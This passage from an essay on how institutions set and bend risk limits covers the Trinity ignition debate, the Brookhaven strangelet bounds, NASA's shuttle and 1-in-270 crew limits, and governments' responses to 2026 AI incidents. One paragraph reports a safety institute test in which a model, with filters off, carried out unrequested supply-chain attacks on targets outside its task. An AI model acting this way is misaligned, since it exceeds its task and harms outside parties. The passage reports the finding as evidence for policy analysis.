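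Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected Buck's story for decades, though his explanations varied. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", in which case Buck may have understood Compton correctly.

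Bethe was right about the physics, but his later certainty may not reflect how confident scientists were in 1945. Shortly after the war he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Wellerstein thinks Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was probably playing down the concern. Teller, in an interview for Web of Stories, recalled that later work had strengthened the assurance from "one in a million" to one in many trillions. Someone may have mentioned a figure of about that size during the war, or Teller may only have been using "one in a million" as a common way to say "very unlikely".

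Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it. Kent reasonably infers that he did say something like this, but that is weak evidence that a limit of three in a million governed the decision. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance" of ending mankind, which taken literally is a limit of zero. We might also expect an estimate "slightly less" than the limit from someone who chose both numbers afterwards, much as some auditors did in the experiment described earlier. Horgan has since given the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter.

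### A collider that started without a limit

The American government faced a similar question in 1999, when a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was nearly ready. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speculative form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Two groups of physicists argued from theory that this would not happen. They also calculated upper bounds on the risk, based on the fact that cosmic rays had not already destroyed the Moon or many stars.

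One group put the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million and said that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent objected that, at that level of risk, running it for 500 million years could make destruction more likely than not. He also multiplied the bound by the world's population to get 120 expected deaths. The other group said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group removed the phrase and declined to judge what risk would be acceptable.

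As Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again after the revision. He argued that, to be consistent with radiation safety rules, the risk could be no higher than about 1 in a quadrillion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Whether or not his number is right, the problem is that nobody had agreed on a limit before the bounds were calculated, so the physicists could describe whatever bound they obtained as comfortable. In fairness to the physicists, the bounds were upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and the physicists considered the theoretical argument sufficient by itself.

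### NASA's estimates and its 1-in-270 limit

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

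The shuttle programme lost Challenger and its crew on its 25th flight. Management's estimate implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle by then, while the engineers' estimate implied a chance of more than 1 in 5. This single accident was therefore strong evidence for the engineers' estimate over management's.

The managers need not have been more willing than the engineers to take risks, since they believed the risk was a thousand times smaller.

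NASA later set a risk limit in its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX for spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The chance that a mission would kill or permanently disable anyone on board could be no higher than 1 in 270. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* compares this with 1 in 90 for the shuttle at the end of its programme. It also reports that NASA's safety advisory panel found, in the year before test flights were due to start, that neither company had yet met the limit.

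The contracts set a clear risk limit, but NASA's wider documentation was inconsistent. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays*, senior officials listed documents that set the limit at 1 in 150, 1 in 200 or 1 in 270, and agreed that this was confusing. A spacecraft with an estimated risk of 1 in 180 would have met the loosest limit and failed the other two. The officials said the programme had to meet 1 in 270 or ask NASA headquarters for a waiver.

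The estimate was uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the programme in 2018. The space journalist Leonard David reported that GAO found NASA had no consistent way of calculating the risk, so the result could depend on who at the agency did the analysis. GAO recommended that NASA decide and document how it would determine its risk tolerance before certifying either spacecraft.

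According to GAO's record of what became of that recommendation, NASA's programme documented that Boeing had met the 1-in-270 requirement in August 2019 and that SpaceX had met it in March 2020. NASA therefore did not need a waiver on this point, but the record gives neither company's estimate. Both companies may have made their spacecraft safer after the panel's warning, or NASA may have settled on a more favourable method of calculation. An outsider can't tell how much each contributed without the estimates and the assumptions behind them.

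*NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program*, a report by NASA's inspector general, says that NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020 but has still not certified Boeing's Starliner, because three flight tests uncovered many unexpected problems. A 2019 calculation had shown Starliner meeting the risk limit before any of those tests, so meeting the limit settled little. NASA's refusal to certify Starliner after the tests is better evidence of caution than that calculation was.

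Crew Dragon has flown 12 crewed missions since certification, too few to confirm its estimate either. A spacecraft with a 1-in-270 risk would complete 12 missions without a loss about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for one as dangerous as the late shuttle.

### Lowering the estimate and waiving the limit

An agency that wants to go ahead with a flight has two ways to keep its official risk limit without making the spacecraft safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is 1 in 270 and the engineers' best estimate is 1 in 150. The agency can ask for a new analysis that assumes astronauts will spot most damage before re-entry, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 280. Or it can leave the estimate alone and have a senior official approve the flight as an exception.

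Granting a waiver is more honest than lowering the estimate, provided the agency publishes the waiver. The original estimate stays on record along with the name of someone who accepted it, so outsiders learn that the agency was willing to accept a risk of at least 1 in 150 on that occasion. Lowering the estimate hides this and makes the limit appear to have worked. The shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have met NASA's later limit, since it was 370 times lower.

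Lower estimates are sometimes correct. New tests may show that a part is stronger than engineers feared, and an agency that could never revise a figure downwards would have little reason to run tests. To separate learning from wishful thinking, an agency can have two teams make their estimates independently, record both before anyone compares them with the limit, and require a written reason for any later change. Under such a process, the engineers and managers Feynman described would have had to explain why their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

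Waivers can also become routine. An official who has approved 1 in 150 will find it easier to approve 1 in 140 next time, particularly if nothing went wrong. After several exceptions, an outsider can learn much more about the risk the agency accepts from the list of waivers than from the 1-in-270 limit. An agency can also get the effect of a waiver without granting one, by applying the most lenient of several limits or postponing when a limit takes effect.

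### Governments after the AI incidents of 2026

The incidents described in the previous section, from the attack on Hugging Face to the probing of American government websites, crossed no official risk threshold because there was no official probability of harm to compare them with. They also caused far less harm than the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage that California's law treats as catastrophic.

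Governments set risk limits for other dangerous systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that defines thresholds for acceptable risk. For AI, an observer has to look at each government's actions and first check whether the incidents could have caused them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so a measure already settled by then can't be a response.

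| Step in 2026 | Could the incidents have prompted it? | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI services take effect, 15 July | No | Yes, but on a different subject |
| EU delays its duties for high-risk AI, 27 July | No; the Commission proposed the delay in 2025 | It postpones binding duties |
| EU gains power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, 2 August | No; the AI Act had already set the date | Yes |
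| UK government's AI update lists no frontier AI bill, 7 September | It came afterwards | No new duty |
| US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel, 25 September | Possibly | No |
| White House accord with six companies, 29 September | Possibly | No |
| US regulator confirms an investigation of AI developers, 30 September | It reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role | It could lead to binding orders |

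All the measures in the table that already bind developers were in progress before the attack. The new steps that may have been responses to it were voluntary or diplomatic.

The White House accord came closest to a direct answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police", and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States would not put on the brakes. Axios reported that by mid-September he had dismissed the need for any guardrail beyond a strong and smart president.

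The accord could still matter, because an auditor with real access might find a problem that a company would have missed or hidden. But the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, so it shows almost nothing about the level at which the government would make one stop. In October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. A new office can later lead to rules, but a government gives up little by creating one.

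The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more legal power than the accord provides. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have been its original cause. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, which the White House may have ordered, can't have been a response to the breach either, because the suspension came first, in June.

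The European Union tightened and loosened its AI rules within a week. From August the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and could restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The EU also delayed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than planned, according to the National Law Review. Those duties mostly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the delay is not evidence that Europe became more tolerant of agents breaking into computers. It does resemble a waiver, because the requirements stay in the law but companies have longer to meet them. The Commission's tolerance for risk will be clearer once it restricts a model, or publicly decides not to after finding a serious risk.

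Britain had measurements but no published limit to compare them with. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the government's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. These are rates of behaviour in a test without the usual protections, not probabilities of real harm. Even if the institute could convert them into such probabilities, ministers would have no published figure for judging whether the risk was too high. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September, a week after the government's update, but it can't make the government introduce one.

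After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, China and the United States agreed to talk about AI. Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The channel could make an accident less likely to turn into a military crisis, which players in RAND's exercises also wanted, but it limits neither country's developers. China's July rules bind companies, the South China Morning Post reported, but they cover AI services that imitate people and don't help predict how Beijing would respond to an AI agent that broke into a bank.

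These governments can act without a numerical risk limit. In the 1970s, biologists worried that combining the DNA of different organisms might create dangerous germs. According to AI Impacts, scientists called for a moratorium on some experiments in 1974 and kept to it, even though Paul Berg, who led the committee behind it, later recalled that its members thought there was probably little or no risk. After a conference set guidelines in 1975, the National Institutes of Health made following them a condition of funding. This turned a voluntary restraint into a binding one for the researchers it funded, without anyone agreeing on an acceptable probability of disaster. The White House could do something similar by making the accord's promises a condition of federal contracts.

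### Why a government's threshold is harder to infer

A large developer may release several models a year, each giving outsiders some evidence of the risk it will accept, but a government may go years without voting on a binding limit. Its inaction could mean that ministers considered the danger and accepted it, or that the subject never reached the cabinet. Even when a government clearly refuses a limit, outsiders can't tell whether it accepts a high risk or believes the risk is low. Trump's remarks are equally consistent with accepting a large risk for the sake of American leadership and with believing that the risk is tiny.

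Governments also have more possible motives than companies for the same decision. A president might refuse to slow development because he wants to outpace China, please investors, keep electricity and construction projects going, or avoid looking frightened before a negotiation. A government that does impose a limit might be protecting jobs or punishing a company it dislikes. Anthropic, for example, had a dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. If the government restricted one of Anthropic's models soon after such a dispute, outsiders could not safely attribute the restriction to risk. They would learn more from a similar restriction on a politically friendly company.

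A government's decisions may also come from people with different thresholds. Suppose one administration tolerates a 5 per cent risk and its successor only 0.5 per cent. The first would proceed at 3 per cent, and the second would halt at 1 per cent. An observer who pooled these decisions might conclude that the country had no consistent threshold, even though each administration had one. Similarly, the European delay and enforcement powers came from laws that legislators negotiated at different times, and neither describes any one official's view.

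Secrecy may be the hardest problem, because outsiders need to know what risk the government believed it was taking. Officials hold intelligence about who might misuse AI, and they may restrict a project without announcing it. In the atomic case, the public first heard of Compton's supposed limit 14 years after the test, and the 1946 calculation stayed classified until 1979. Wiescher and Langanke report that in the early 1950s the government had physicists at Oak Ridge gather evidence by measuring how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but for security reasons did not tell them directly why.
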